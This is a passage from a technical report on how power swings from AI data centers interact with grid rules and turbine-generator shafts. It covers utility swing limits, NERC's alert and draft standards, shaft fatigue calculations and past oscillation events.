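| Alberta Electric System Operator | 16 kW per 100 milliseconds and 160 kW in total, for forced oscillations | Draft in May 2026 | Fails: 80,000 kW |
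| American Transmission Company | 25 MW in less than 5 seconds, for loads over 200 MW | Proposed in May 2026 | Doesn't apply: site too small |
| Southern Company | No number; loads must minimize swings in four frequency bands, with automatic disconnection if they persist | A requirement in May 2026 | Falls in two of the bands |

Alberta's draft limits are so small that a developer should confirm them with the operator before designing anything. A single Vera Rubin rack can draw more than 160 kW, so the draft as written would allow almost no visible swing. Southern Company's bands run from 0.1 to 2 Hz and from 5 to 55 Hz. Power plants can swing against one another across the network at frequencies in the lower band, and turbine shafts tend to twist at those in the upper band.

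The dates of the Texas and Long Island limits come from *DC-TORQ* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study by engineers at Dartmouth College and New England's grid operator. ERCOT's wording has changed in a way that matters to a site where jobs often fail. In February, *Large Load Power Variation Requirement Consideration* (Zhang and Rose, 2026) proposed that load power should not "repetitively" change by more than 10 MW in five seconds, and explained that infrequent larger steps wouldn't break the limit. In June, *Large Computational Load (LCL) Power Variation Limit Discussion* (Zhang and Rose, 2026) omitted the word "repetitively". Under a literal reading of the June wording, a single failed job that shed 40 MW in a fifth of a second would violate the limit. ERCOT may not intend this, so a developer should ask before signing a connection agreement.

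The June version also excludes power changes slower than 0.1 Hz. The main frequency of the 22-second trace, 0.045 Hz, is below that cutoff. Its dips would still count if they were steep, because steep edges contain higher frequencies, but a gradual fall in load over half a minute would mostly be excluded.

#### Why 10 MW?

ERCOT chose its limit after a computer study of the Texas grid. Zhang and Rose simulated load swings of different sizes at every connection point of 100 kilovolts or more and counted the affected power stations. They assumed that a generator could tolerate a continuous swing of 1% of its rating. The number of affected stations rose steeply as the load swing grew toward 25 MW.

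Hossain and colleagues complain that utilities haven't given a solid justification for their limits. The Texas screening provides part of that justification, but all of its results depend on the 1% assumption. Zhang and Rose themselves acknowledge that generator owners can't say exactly how much torque variation is acceptable.

Tang and colleagues object to any limit that is the same at all frequencies. They modeled a standard test network of ten generators, using shaft data from three real units. At one connection point, the largest safe amplitude was 1.17 MW at 22.39 Hz, but away from the shafts' natural frequencies it was hundreds or even thousands of megawatts. ERCOT's limit of 10 MW from peak to trough permits an amplitude of 5 MW, which is more than four times the largest safe amplitude in the model at the worst frequency and needlessly strict at most others. These are simulated values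 for one network, but they show that meeting ERCOT's limit wouldn't guarantee the safety of a nearby turbine.

A software update can undermine a limit tuned to frequency by changing how fast a training job's power swings, so a site that avoids 22 Hz one month could reach it the next. Tailored limits also require a detailed study of each new load. In ERCOT's framework, once one data center uses the whole margin at a location, the next one connected there must keep its power almost flat. Zhang and Rose therefore favor a simple rule for all sites, even though several sites that each obey it could swing together and exceed 10 MW in total.

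For an owner with a turbine on site or nearby, the practical course is to treat the uniform limit as a starting point, ask the manufacturer for the turbine's natural frequencies, and check the recording for power swings at those frequencies.

### A worked example

The site in the table's last column draws power in an ideal square wave, switching instantly between 20 MW and 100 MW every half second. This 80 MW swing is eight times ERCOT's proposed limit.

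The Long Island limit requires the Fourier transform. A square wave that repeats once a second contains smooth waves at 1, 3, 5, 7 Hz and so on, but none at the even numbers. Its amplitude around the middle value of 60 MW is 40 MW, and the component at each odd frequency *n* is

4 × 40 ÷ (π × *n*) = 50.9 ÷ *n* MW.

The 5 Hz component is 10.2 MW and the 6 Hz component is zero, so their sum is 10.2 MW, nearly three times the 3.5 MW limit.

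When power rises and falls more slowly, the high-frequency parts of the swing get smaller. The next table shows the same 80 MW swing with longer rise and fall times, and adds a small, fast wave for contrast.

| Load pattern | Peak-to-peak swing | Largest Long Island value | ERCOT (10 MW) | Long Island (3.5 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Hz, instant edges | 80 MW | 10.2 MW | Fails | Fails |
| 1 Hz, edges of 0.1 second | 80 MW | 6.5 MW | Fails | Fails |
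| 1 Hz, edges of 0.2 seconds | 80 MW | 1.6 MW | Fails | Passes |
| Smooth 12 Hz wave | 8 MW | 4.0 MW | Passes | Fails |

Stretching each edge to a fifth of a second is enough to meet Long Island's limits, but the load still changes by 80 MW, at 400 MW per second, which an islanded turbine would have to handle. The 12 Hz wave has the opposite result. It is small enough for ERCOT's limits but concentrated in the frequency range where shafts are most likely to respond. A supplier's claim that its equipment makes a site "grid compliant" is therefore of little use unless the supplier specifies which grid.

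In real recordings, a job's rhythm drifts and seldom falls on a whole number of hertz, so its power spreads across neighboring steps in the list. That is presumably why Long Island adds two steps together. An engineer should run the calculation on the recorded data and report the worst ten seconds as well as a typical period.

### NERC's alert and the rules that followed

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the continent's main power grids. On May 4, 2026, it issued a Level 3 alert titled *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*. NERC uses "computational load" to mean data centers and cryptocurrency mines. It had found through an earlier Level 2 alert that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for such loads.

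The new alert went to transmission owners, planners and grid operators, not to data centers. It lists seven "Essential Actions":

1. Collect detailed data for computer models of each site, including its ramp rates, UPS settings and the split between training, inference and other uses.
2. Study how much of this load an area can take before it becomes unstable.
3. Review a site again when it grows, changes its electrical settings or switches to a very different use, such as from data storage to AI training.
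4. Test new sites before they enter service, where possible at full load and no load with the computers running.
5. Prevent ordinary, quickly cleared faults from disconnecting these sites.
6. Install recorders that run continuously at low resolution and capture events at high resolution.
7. Set up direct communication between grid operators and the sites.

None of the seven actions sets a maximum size for a power swing. The modeling data include the largest expected ramps up and down, but in megawatts per minute. A load that drops and recovers every second could have almost no net change over a minute, so a developer could report these ramps accurately without revealing the swings that matter most to a turbine. The recorders in the sixth action should eventually capture those swings.

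Recipients had to acknowledge the alert by May 11 and answer a questionnaire by August 3. The questionnaire asked how much work each action would take, from "low effort" to "cumbersome", and whether the company needed outside help. Each company also had to say whether its current practice included the actions that applied to its type of company. If not, it had to give a year for the change or explain why it planned no change.

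NERC's rules require companies to acknowledge an alert of this kind and report on their progress, but the alert states that it isn't a reliability standard and that companies face no penalty for not taking the actions in it. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) misleadingly describes them as actions that companies "must implement". They may still be binding on a developer in practice, because a utility can write the same demands into its connection requirements.

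Enforceable rules need approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). FERC's July 16 order, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), requires NERC to file its first standards for these loads by December 31, 2026, and a plan for further standards by March 1, 2027.

NERC published three drafts in August, and Meier summarizes them:

- **CLO-001** covers connection studies and the data for computer models.
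- **CLO-002** covers operating data, instructions from grid operators and communications.
- **CLO-003** covers protection settings and recorders, including the one at the main transformer.

The registration rules proposed alongside the standards would apply to sites of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kilovolts or above. The May alert had mentioned a lower threshold of 20 MW at 60 kilovolts. Initial ballots ran from September 9 to 18, and NERC aimed for its board to adopt the standards in December.

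The drafts deliberately omit technical details that are still changing, and they set no numerical limit on power swings. NERC's next priority is ride-through, meaning a site's ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance. Meier reports that on July 22 about 3.8 GW of data center demand dropped off Dominion's network after a fault that the grid's protection had cleared normally. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) describes a Texas rule, approved on July 9 and in force since August 1, that also concerns ride-through. A site could comply with that rule while its power draw still swung by 80 MW every second.

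The proposed standards cover only sites supplied through equipment connected to the main grid, so a fully islanded campus would have no external limit on its power swings. Its owner would need to agree on a limit with the generators' manufacturers, write it into the warranty and keep recordings that show whether the site stayed within it.

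## Calculating fatigue in turbine and generator shafts

To calculate fatigue, an engineer starts with a recording of the power at the generator's terminals and works out how much torque a swing in power puts on the shaft, how far the shaft twists, how much stress the twist causes, and how much of the metal's life that stress uses up. Many swings use up none. The most dangerous swings repeat at a torsional mode, a frequency at which the shaft naturally twists back and forth.

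The data center studies below simulated what a load could do to a shaft. None examined a broken shaft from a data center.

### The Mohave failures

Electrical oscillations have broken large shafts before. Hossain and colleagues recount that the shaft system at the Mohave power plant in the American Southwest failed in 1970 and 1971.

Power companies put capacitors in series with some long transmission lines so the lines can carry more power. A line with such a capacitor has a natural frequency, for example 40 Hz. In a generator turning in step with a 60 Hz grid, a 40 Hz current produces a torque that pulsates at the difference, 20 Hz. If the shaft has a torsional mode near 20 Hz, it begins to twist, and the twisting and the current strengthen each other. Engineers call this subsynchronous resonance because it occurs below the grid's frequency.

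Zhang and Rose use Mohave as their example of what such oscillations can do to a generator. Mohave is good evidence that an electrical oscillation can break a steel shaft, but weaker evidence that a data center can, because the line and the shaft there amplified each other's oscillations without a fluctuating load driving them.

The two causes can also combine. Tang and colleagues simulated a 50 MW data center beside a generator whose line had a series capacitor. When the load varied by just 1 MW above and below its average, at 24.73 Hz, the shaft torque reached 1.95 times the torque at the machine's full rating in their equations, and 1.62 times in a more detailed simulation. A developer planning a site near a line with series capacitors should therefore ask the grid company for a study even if the site's load will vary only slightly.

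### From a power swing to torque

When the load swings, each generator supplies a share of the change. Hossain and colleagues call this share the interaction factor, which is the change in the generator's output divided by the change in the load. In their small test grid, one generator had a factor of 0.28 for a data center at one location and 0.80 at another. On an islanded site, the factors of all the generators must add up to about 1. If five identical 30 MW turbines carry a load that swings by 80 MW, each turbine's output swings by 16 MW, more than half its rating.

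Torque is power divided by rotational speed. A generator's speed hardly changes, so a 10% swing in its electrical power is very nearly a 10% swing in the torque its magnetic field exerts on its rotor.

The whole calculation can be followed for a 60 MVA hydro generator at the Grand Coulee Dam in Washington State, because enough of its dimensions are public. (MVA, or megavolt-amperes, is the usual unit for a generator's rating and is close to its rating in megawatts.) *Assessing Risks of Hydro-Generator Shaft Fatigue from Data Center Load Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) models this unit at about 80% load, with a data center making its output swing by about 3 MW from peak to trough. The generator turns at 200 revolutions per minute, or 20.9 radians per second, so 1 p.u. of torque is 60 million watts ÷ 20.9, or about 2.9 million newton-meters. The 3 MW swing varies the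 electrical torque by 0.025 p.u. above and below its average.

### From torque to twist

A turbine-generator is a row of heavy masses, such as turbine stages and the generator's rotor, joined by lengths of shaft that act as stiff springs. For each mass, engineers write an equation for how its speed changes:

2*H*ᵣ × d*ω*ᵣ/d*t* = *T*ₘᵣ − *T*ₑᵣ − *K*ᵣ₋₁(*δ*ᵣ − *δ*ᵣ₋₁) − *K*ᵣ(*δ*ᵣ − *δ*ᵣ₊₁) − *D*ᵣ₋₁(*ω*ᵣ − *ω*ᵣ₋₁) − *D*ᵣ(*ω*ᵣ − *ω*ᵣ₊₁) − *C*ᵣ*ω*ᵣ

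A second equation links speed to angle: d*δ*ᵣ/d*t* = *ω*₀*ω*ᵣ. The symbols are:

- ***r*** numbers the masses along the shaft. Shaft section *r* joins mass *r* to mass *r* + 1.
- ***t*** is time in seconds.
- ***ω*ᵣ** is how far the mass's speed differs from normal, as a fraction of normal speed.
- ***ω*₀** is the grid's frequency in radians per second, 377 on a 60 Hz grid.
- ***δ*ᵣ** is the mass's angle in electrical radians, relative to a reference that turns at normal speed. To get the physical angle *θ*ᵣ, multiply *δ*ᵣ by 2 and divide by the generator's number of magnetic poles.
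- ***H*ᵣ** is the inertia constant in seconds: the energy stored in the spinning mass divided by the machine's rating.
- ***T*ₘᵣ** is the driving torque from the steam, gas or water, which acts only on turbine masses.
- ***T*ₑᵣ** is the electrical torque, which acts only on the generator's rotor.
- ***K*ᵣ** is the stiffness of shaft section *r*.
- ***D*ᵣ** is the damping between neighboring masses, and ***C*ᵣ** is the damping on the mass itself, for example from water or bearings.

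The data center's load swing enters through *T*ₑᵣ and alternately speeds up and slows down the rotor. The rotor then pulls on the adjacent masses through the *K* terms, which sends the twist along the shaft.

A shaft has one fewer torsional mode than it has masses. With only a turbine and a generator there is a single mode, at a frequency of

*f* = (1 ÷ 2π) × √[*k* × (1/*I*ₜ + 1/*I*g)]

where *k* is the shaft's stiffness in newton-meters per radian and *I*ₜ and *I*g are the moments of inertia of the turbine and generator. For the Grand Coulee unit, *k* is 208 million, *I*ₜ is 90,600 kg·m² and *I*g is 653,000 kg·m². That gives 8.14 Hz, the same frequency that Chatterjee and colleagues list. They set the data center to swing at exactly this rate.

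In the simulation, the shaft torque averaged 0.692 p.u. and varied by 0.089 p.u. above and below that average, about three and a half times the variation in electrical torque. Dividing these torques by the shaft's stiffness gives a steady twist of about 0.55 degrees, with an oscillation of 0.07 degrees either side.

### From twist to stress

For a solid round shaft, the stress at the surface is

*σ*ᵣ = *G* × *R*ᵣ × (*θ*ᵣ₊₁ − *θ*ᵣ) ÷ *l*ᵣ

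where *σ*ᵣ is the stress in section *r*, *G* is the steel's resistance to shearing (about 83 billion pascals), *R*ᵣ is the shaft's radius, *l*ᵣ is the section's length, and the bracket is the twist between its ends in radians. A thicker or shorter shaft therefore suffers more stress from the same twist, although it also takes more torque to twist it that far.

If the torque is known, *τ* = *T* × *R* ÷ *J* is easier to use. Here *τ* is the shear stress, *T* the torque in newton-meters and *J* a measure of the cross-section. For a hollow shaft, *J* is π(*D*⁴ − *d*⁴) ÷ 32, where *D* and *d* are now the outer and inner diameters. The Grand Coulee shaft has an outer diameter of 686 mm and an inner diameter of 160 mm. Its average stress is 31.4 megapascals (MPa) and its alternating stress is 4.05 MPa.

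These are nominal stresses, calculated for a smooth cylinder. A keyway or a sharp change in diameter can raise the local stress severalfold, and cracks usually start there.

### From stress to consumed life

Testing laboratories repeatedly load samples of a metal until they break, then plot the stress against the number of cycles survived to produce an S–N curve. For steel, the curve flattens at the endurance limit, the stress below which repeated loading does practically no damage.

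The fatigue limit of a real shaft is much lower than that of a polished laboratory sample. Chatterjee and colleagues start from half the steel's ultimate strength or 290 MPa, whichever is less. They then multiply by factors for surface finish (typically 0.4–0.5 for a forged surface), size (0.5–0.6 for a large shaft) and reliability, and by 0.577 to convert from bending to twisting. With the midpoints of the two ranges and no reliability factor, 290 MPa becomes 41.4 MPa.

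A working shaft also carries a steady load, which leaves less room for alternating stress. The Goodman correction allows for this:

1 ÷ *n* = *τ*ₐ ÷ *S*ₛₑ + *τ*ₘ ÷ *S*ₛᵤ

Here *τ*ₐ is the alternating stress, half the difference between the highest and lowest stresses, and *τ*ₘ is the average stress. *S*ₛₑ is the endurance limit in shear, *S*ₛᵤ is the shear stress that would break the steel if applied once, and *n* is the safety factor. If *n* is above 1, the shaft should last indefinitely. With an illustrative *S*ₛᵤ of 400 MPa, the sum is 4.05/41.4 + 31.4/400 = 0.176, so *n* is 5.7. Chatterjee and colleagues got 5.9 for the steel they assumed. If a keyway tripled the alternating stress, *n* would fall to 2.7, which is still safe.

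When the stress is above the limit, each cycle uses up part of the shaft's life. The Palmgren-Miner sum adds up the parts:

*M* = *n*₁/*N*₁ + *n*₂/*N*₂ + *n*₃/*N*₃ + …

Each numbered *n* is the number of cycles at one stress level, and the matching *N* is the number that would break the shaft at that level. Failure becomes likely when *M* reaches 1. Real stress is irregular, so engineers first use rainflow counting to sort the stress recording into separate cycles. The sum ignores the order of the cycles, and a shaft's actual life can differ considerably from the predicted one.

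Suppose a shaft can survive 10 million cycles at one stress and 1 million at a higher one. At 20 Hz, it goes through 1.73 million cycles a day. A day at the lower stress uses 17% of the shaft's life, and four hours at the higher stress use another 29%. A shaft vibrating at a 20 Hz torsional mode can therefore fail within days if the stress exceeds its endurance limit. At one swing every two seconds, the same number of cycles would take 40 times as long.

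### How much variation a generator can bear

Hossain and colleagues worked backward from the endurance limit to find the largest power variation that would cause no fatigue damage. Tesla helped fund the work and employs two of the paper's five authors.

The researchers' small test grid had two conventional generators. At the worst frequency, the safe amplitude was 1.17% of the first generator's rating (10.56 MW) and 1.02% of the second's (9.18 MW). They divided 9.18 MW by the second generator's interaction factor of 0.2834 to get a limit of 32.39 MW for a data center at one location. They then simulated a swing of that size at 20 Hz, chosen to match a torsional mode, and the stress stayed within bounds.

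The shortcut of dividing by an interaction factor gave conservative limits. A full model of the same grid gave a limit of 71 MW at that location. At a second location, the shortcut gave 11 MW and the full model gave 74 MW.

A limit of 1% looks strict beside older guidance. According to Hossain and colleagues, an IEEE working group advised in 1980 that a single switching operation is safe for a turbine's shaft if it changes the generator's output by less than 50% of its rating. The twisting from a single step has time to die away, but when pushes repeat at the shaft's natural frequency, each one adds to the motion left by the last.

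In a larger test grid, the researchers placed data centers at twelve locations and let each one's power draw vary by as much as would be safe if it were the only one. Together they put a variation of 55.62 MW on a generator that could bear 18.76 MW. Rainflow counting and the Palmgren-Miner sum showed that a section of the modeled shaft would break. To keep every shaft safe, the researchers had to cut the total variation allowed across the twelve sites from 752 MW to 122 MW.

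This result assumes a worst case in which the swings from all twelve sites add up and their main frequency is 7.8 Hz, again chosen to match a torsional mode. Twelve real sites running unrelated jobs would rarely swing at the same frequency, let alone in phase. The assumption is more realistic for several halls on one campus, which can share a single job.

ERCOT calculated its own 1% more simply. Zhang and Rose divided an endurance limit of 0.1 p.u. of torque by an amplification of 10, and offered both numbers as examples. A few months earlier, in the presentation *Investigation into Vulnerability of Synchronous Machines to Large Load Subsynchronous Active Power* (2025), ERCOT's consultants at Electranix had asked the industry for guidance on endurance limits and added, "For example, 0.1 pu torque?" Hossain and colleagues' calculation from material properties gives the 1% some independent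 support, but only for the shafts and steel they modeled.

For comparison, the Grand Coulee figures and the illustrative steel above imply an endurance limit of about 0.8 p.u. for a smooth shaft, or 0.3 p.u. if a keyway triples the stress. An endurance limit from the manufacturer would reduce the uncertainty more than any refinement of the simulations.

### Limits that change with frequency

Tang and colleagues get their limit for each frequency from a simple division:

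*P*(*f*) = *E* ÷ |*A*(*f*)|

*P*(*f*) is the largest safe amplitude of the data center's power swing at frequency *f*. *E* is the torque the shaft can endure, also set at 0.1 p.u., and *A*(*f*) is the shaft torque that each megawatt of swing produces. The limit is the lowest *P*(*f*) for any shaft section on any generator.

The paper's limit of 1.17 MW comes from a simulation of a ten-generator test grid, in which a data center's load varied by 20 MW either side of its average. At 22.39 Hz, the torque in one shaft swung by 3.41 p.u. from peak to trough. The amplitude is half of that, 1.71 p.u., so each megawatt of load variation produced 0.085 p.u. of torque. Dividing 0.1 p.u. by 0.085 p.u. per megawatt gives the limit. At frequencies away from the torsional modes, the limit is hundreds of times higher because each megawatt produces far less torque.

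The generator's output varied by 26 MW, more than the 20 MW variation at the data center. Near resonance, the moving shaft drives power back into the grid, so a simple share of the load variation can be a poor estimate of the variation at a machine.

The largest torque also depended on where the data center was on the grid, ranging from 2.5 to 11.5 p.u. across the locations tested. Three of the generators had their highest torque at a frequency that belonged mainly to another machine with the same type of shaft. An owner who knows only one generator's frequencies could therefore miss the frequency that produces the highest torque in that generator.

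#### How quickly the torque builds up

The torque takes time to reach these levels. While the load keeps swinging at the torsional mode, the torque reaches a fraction 1 − e^(−*st*) of its final size after *t* seconds, where *s* is the damping rate. For the 22.39 Hz mode, *s* is 0.235 per second. Setting the fraction to 0.99 gives

*t* = ln(100) ÷ 0.235 = 4.605 ÷ 0.235 = 19.6 seconds.

Tang and colleagues' detailed simulation took 19.1 seconds, during which the load swings about 440 times. Even a one-second burst reaches 21% of the full torque, or about 0.7 p.u. from peak to trough in this example.

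Weak damping makes a resonance strong, but also slow to build up and limited to a narrow range of frequencies. The table applies the same formula to the three worst frequencies in the study. The last column shows roughly how far the load's frequency can be from the mode's before the torque falls by 30%.

| Torsional mode | Safe amplitude | Time to 99% of full torque | Frequency error that cuts torque by 30% |
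|---|---|---|---|
| 19.08 Hz | 1.7 MW | 3.6 minutes | 0.003 Hz |
| 22.39 Hz | 1.17 MW | 20 seconds | 0.04 Hz |
| 30.05 Hz | 1.8 MW | 9 minutes | 0.001 Hz |

To produce the full torque at 30.05 Hz, a load would have to hold its frequency to about one part in 20,000 for nine minutes, which a training job is unlikely to do. The 22.39 Hz mode is a more realistic danger because it builds up sooner and tolerates more frequency drift.

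### Why the hydro generators fared better

Chatterjee and colleagues at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory also modeled a 715 MVA unit at Grand Coulee, which has a torsional mode at 6.26 Hz, under a load swing of about 50 MW. The unit's safety factor was 3.8. They concluded that neither unit faced an immediate fatigue problem, even though both loads swung at the worst possible frequency and by several times Hossain and colleagues' 1%.

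One reason is that water resists the turbine's back-and-forth motion, which damps the oscillation. Another is that a hydro generator's rotor is usually much heavier than its turbine, so the electrical torque mostly speeds up and slows down the rotor, and little of it passes through the shaft. The rotor has 7.2 times the turbine's inertia in the 60 MVA unit and 12.7 times in the larger unit. In a third unit with a mode at 17 Hz, lowering this ratio reduced the frequency and increased the torque. Kaplan turbines, which have propeller-like blades, tend to have lower ratios than other types, so they deserve a closer look.

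The safety factors are only illustrative because the shaft data come from a 1979 government study, the type of steel isn't public, and a refurbishment may have changed the rotors since then. Damping is also hard to measure in a hydro turbine, and the researchers found that reducing it modestly raised the torque substantially. The results don't apply to gas turbines, which lack the damping that water provides.

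### Does training reach these frequencies?

Most training jobs repeat less than a few times a second, while the torsional modes in these studies lie between about 6 and 30 Hz. Sharp edges in the load could still excite these modes because they contain higher frequencies, called harmonics. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) shows the effect of harmonics in a simulation, where loads that repeated at 0.2008 and 0.1205 Hz set off large oscillations at 0.6024 Hz, three and five times those rates, respectively. But that was a resonance of the grid, at a frequency far below any shaft's torsional modes.

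Electranix tested shafts in a model that placed a 100 MW generator, with a torsional mode at 12 Hz, near a data center of about the same size.

| Load pattern | Swing at the data center | Swing at the generator | Alternating shaft torque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square wave at 2 Hz | 77 MW | 33 MW | 0.23 p.u. |
| Square wave at 12 Hz | 78 MW | 12 MW | 5.1 p.u. |
| Imitation of a measured AI training load | 86 MW | 6 MW | 0.04 p.u. |
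| The same, with a 12 Hz oscillation added | 89 MW | 8 MW | 0.99 p.u. |

The third row supports the objection, because a load modeled on real training had very little effect on the shaft even though it swung by 86 MW. In the fourth row, adding the 12 Hz content raised the torque more than twentyfold while barely changing the size of the swing. A site that records only the peak-to-peak swing can't tell these two loads apart.

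When Electranix moved the generator electrically further away, the torque from the 2 Hz wave fell by more than half, but the torque from the 12 Hz wave, which was at resonance, fell by only a tenth.

The 2 Hz test probably understates the effect of harmonics, because 12 Hz is six times 2 Hz and a square wave has no even harmonics. At 2.4 Hz, the fifth harmonic would match the mode's frequency with a fifth of the strength of the 12 Hz wave, which implies about 1 p.u. of torque. At 0.48 Hz, which is closer to the pace of many training jobs, the 25th harmonic would produce about 0.2 p.u. That torque would drop to about 0.03 p.u. if each rise and fall took a tenth of a second instead of a few milliseconds.

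Each training round would also have to take almost the same time. If the time per round changes by 1%, a harmonic at 22.39 Hz moves by 0.22 Hz, and the torque in Tang and colleagues' model would fall to about a sixth of its peak. Harmonics can therefore affect a shaft, but only when power changes abruptly and the rounds repeat regularly at a rate that puts a harmonic on the shaft's natural frequency.

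Training may also directly produce faster power swings. Mughees and colleagues note that communication periods of 25–50 milliseconds would put the swing's main frequency at 20–40 Hz, in the same range as the shafts' torsional modes. The capacitors in NVIDIA's newest power shelves should absorb much of this swing, but older racks without them would absorb less.

In *Understanding Risks to Synchronous Machines Due to Load Variability*, Isaacs (2026), a vice-president of Electranix, doubts that the worst case is likely. Isaacs accepts that a full-size oscillation at a torsional mode is possible, because nobody will guarantee what future GPU loads will look like. But the necessary size, frequency, phase and duration must all occur together, and Isaacs asks for help estimating how often they do. None of the studies described here gives such a probability.

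#### Slow swings on an islanded site

When a few machines carry the whole load, shaft torque can be a concern even without resonance. In Electranix's 2 Hz test, the generator took 33 MW of the swing, which made its shaft torque vary by 0.23 p.u. with little or no resonance. That is above the 0.1 p.u. that ERCOT used as an example. On an islanded site, where the generators take all of the swing, the torque could vary even more.

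Slow swings in load also change the generator's speed, which can make turbine blades vibrate. Hossain and colleagues limited the change in frequency to 1.5 Hz for this reason. For example, 100 MW of generators with an inertia constant of 4 seconds might carry a load that switches between 20 and 100 MW every half-second. If the fuel controls hold the turbines at the 60 MW average, the frequency moves about 0.75 Hz either side of normal. If the load switches every full second instead, the frequency moves about 1.5 Hz either side, so slower swings can be worse for the blades.

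### The source of the 23 Hz event

The 23 Hz swing recorded in Texas in 2024 did reach torsional frequencies, but AI training didn't cause it. People often cite the swing as evidence that data centers can reach those frequencies.

*Replicating Real-World 23-Hz Oscillations Caused by Large Electronic Loads* (Fan, Yazdanpanah and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account. On October 25, 2024, a large electronic load on the ERCOT grid dropped by about 300 MW. Phasor measurements from just before the drop gave a false oscillation frequency of 7.5 Hz, and only faster recordings showed the true frequency. The 50 MW figure for the swing comes from tests on November 1.

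The load was almost certainly a cryptocurrency mine. The agenda for ERCOT's *LFLTF Meeting* (2025) lists a talk on a "Crypto Data Center Oscillation Event", and Fan and colleagues reproduced the swing with a model of a mining facility. Unlike training chips, mining machines don't pause together to exchange results.

Fan and colleagues trace the oscillation to the machines' power supplies. Each has a controller that draws more current when an internal voltage drops, to keep that voltage steady. The extra current slightly lowers the voltage arriving from the grid, which reduces the power and causes the controller to draw more current again. Because the controller responds with a delay, it can keep overshooting. The effect grows with the square of the current. In the simulation, the load oscillated at 320 MW but was steady at 240 MW, and the real oscillation also appeared only at around 320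 MW.

The explanation is plausible but not certain, because the site's owner hadn't supplied a model and the researchers adjusted the controller's settings until their simulation matched the recording. The oscillation stopped after a firmware upgrade, which supports their explanation. Meier (2025), in *Large Loads and Their Impact on the Grid*, also gives old firmware as the root cause. Meier warned that the oscillation could have damaged nearby generators and that AI data centers might behave similarly, but reported no damage.

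AI sites have power supplies and UPS units with similar controls, and some data centers have already oscillated:

- In 2017, currents and voltages at Meta's data centers oscillated at 49 and 71 Hz. Both are 11 Hz away from the grid's 60 Hz, so Fan and colleagues infer that the power swung at 11 Hz. An earlier investigation blamed the voltage control in the servers' power supplies.
- The 14.7 Hz oscillation on Dominion Energy's network in Virginia came from a single campus, according to Mughees and colleagues. It began as four nearby hydro units reduced their output. Mishra et al. (2025), in *Understanding the Inception of 14.7 Hz Oscillations Emerging from a Data Center*, attribute it to an unwanted interaction between the grid and the data center's controls, and Fan and colleagues point to the UPS.

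A simulation study, *Sub-Synchronous Control Interaction Risk of Large Data Center Loads* (2026), also singles out the UPS. Its model included motors, lighting and computing equipment, but only the type of UPS that converts all the power to direct current and back had "negative resistance". A UPS of this type draws more current when the voltage falls, so it can strengthen an oscillation that ordinary equipment would damp.

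An unstable controller may be more dangerous to a shaft than the periodic load swings of training, because it can oscillate at a nearly constant frequency for as long as the load stays high, while the harmonics of those swings shift in frequency whenever the job changes. The instability is also easier to fix. If an oscillation appears above a certain load and its frequency stays the same when the training job changes, the operator should reduce the load and ask the power supply and UPS suppliers to check the equipment's settings.

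### Checking a particular machine

The machines in these studies are mostly far larger than the 2.5 MW turbines in the early reports from Memphis, and their torsional frequencies don't apply to smaller units. An owner needs the manufacturer to provide the torsional frequencies of the complete shaft (including any gearbox and the generator), the damping rate of each mode, and the alternating torque that each shaft section can endure at full load.

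The engineer can take the power recorded at the generator's terminals, find its amplitude near each torsional mode, and multiply by the amplification at that mode to get the shaft torque. If the sum of the torques is below the endurance limit, the swings shouldn't be fatiguing the shaft. If it is above, the Palmgren-Miner sum gives a rough estimate of the remaining life. The recording should include the hours of highest load, since controller oscillations may appear only then.

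If the manufacturer can't supply an endurance limit, the engineer can calculate the result for both 0.1 and 0.3 p.u. A shaft that passes at 0.1 is probably safe, and one that fails at 0.3 needs prompt attention. For a shaft that fails at 0.1 but passes at 0.3, Isaacs sensibly advises monitoring for oscillations below the grid's frequency and inspecting the machine more often and more thoroughly until the limits are better known.

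## Finding why a turbine cracked or an engine crankshaft broke

An investigator first needs to know which part cracked, but that detail is missing from every public report of a cracked turbine. It could be the shaft, a blade, the casing or a combustor liner, which is a thin metal wall around the flame. Inspectors often find small cracks in liners and return the liners to service, so a report of "cracks" could mean anything from ordinary wear to a shaft that is about to break.

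| Part | Usual cause of cracks | Load changes most likely to contribute | Typical crack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaft | Repeated twisting or bending | Swings at a torsional mode | Helix near 45 degrees (twisting) or straight across (bending) |
| Blade | Vibration, heat or both | Swings slow enough to change speed or temperature | One crack near the root (vibration) or several short ones at an edge or cooling hole (heat) |
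| Combustor liner | Heating and cooling | Long dips, restarts and trips | Many short, oxidized cracks near holes and welds |
| Casing | Uneven heating of thick metal | Starts, stops and trips | Cracks at corners, flanges and bolt holes |

### Heating and cooling

A turbine makes more power by burning more fuel, which generally makes the gas hotter. The thin edge of a blade heats up before the thicker core, which stops it from expanding and so compresses it. When the gas cools, the edge shrinks first and the core stretches it. After enough repetitions the edge cracks, a process called thermal fatigue. If the surrounding metal prevents all expansion, the stress is

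*σ* = *E* × *α* × Δ*T*

where *E* is the metal's stiffness, *α* is its expansion per degree and Δ*T* is the temperature difference. With typical values for a hot nickel alloy (160 billion pascals and 15 millionths per degree), a difference of 100 °C produces 240 MPa.

A turbine's metal heats and cools more slowly than the gas flowing past it. As a rough assumption, a blade wall responds over about four seconds and a thick casing over about ten minutes. If the gas temperature rises and falls once a second, the blade's temperature changes by only about 4% as much. If each cycle takes 22 seconds, the blade's temperature changes by about 66% as much, while the casing's still barely changes. This suggests that one-second training rounds do little thermal damage and that long dips, checkpoints and restarts do more.

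Siemens Energy's *Impact of the AI datacenter on the nearby generation plant* (2025) similarly divides the risks by the frequency of load changes. It links changes at 5–55 Hz to shaft damage, changes at 0.5–5 Hz to swings against the grid and malfunctioning controls, and changes that are slower or repeated several times a day to mechanical and thermal fatigue. The presentation also promotes the company's smoothing equipment and gives no measurements from a damaged turbine.

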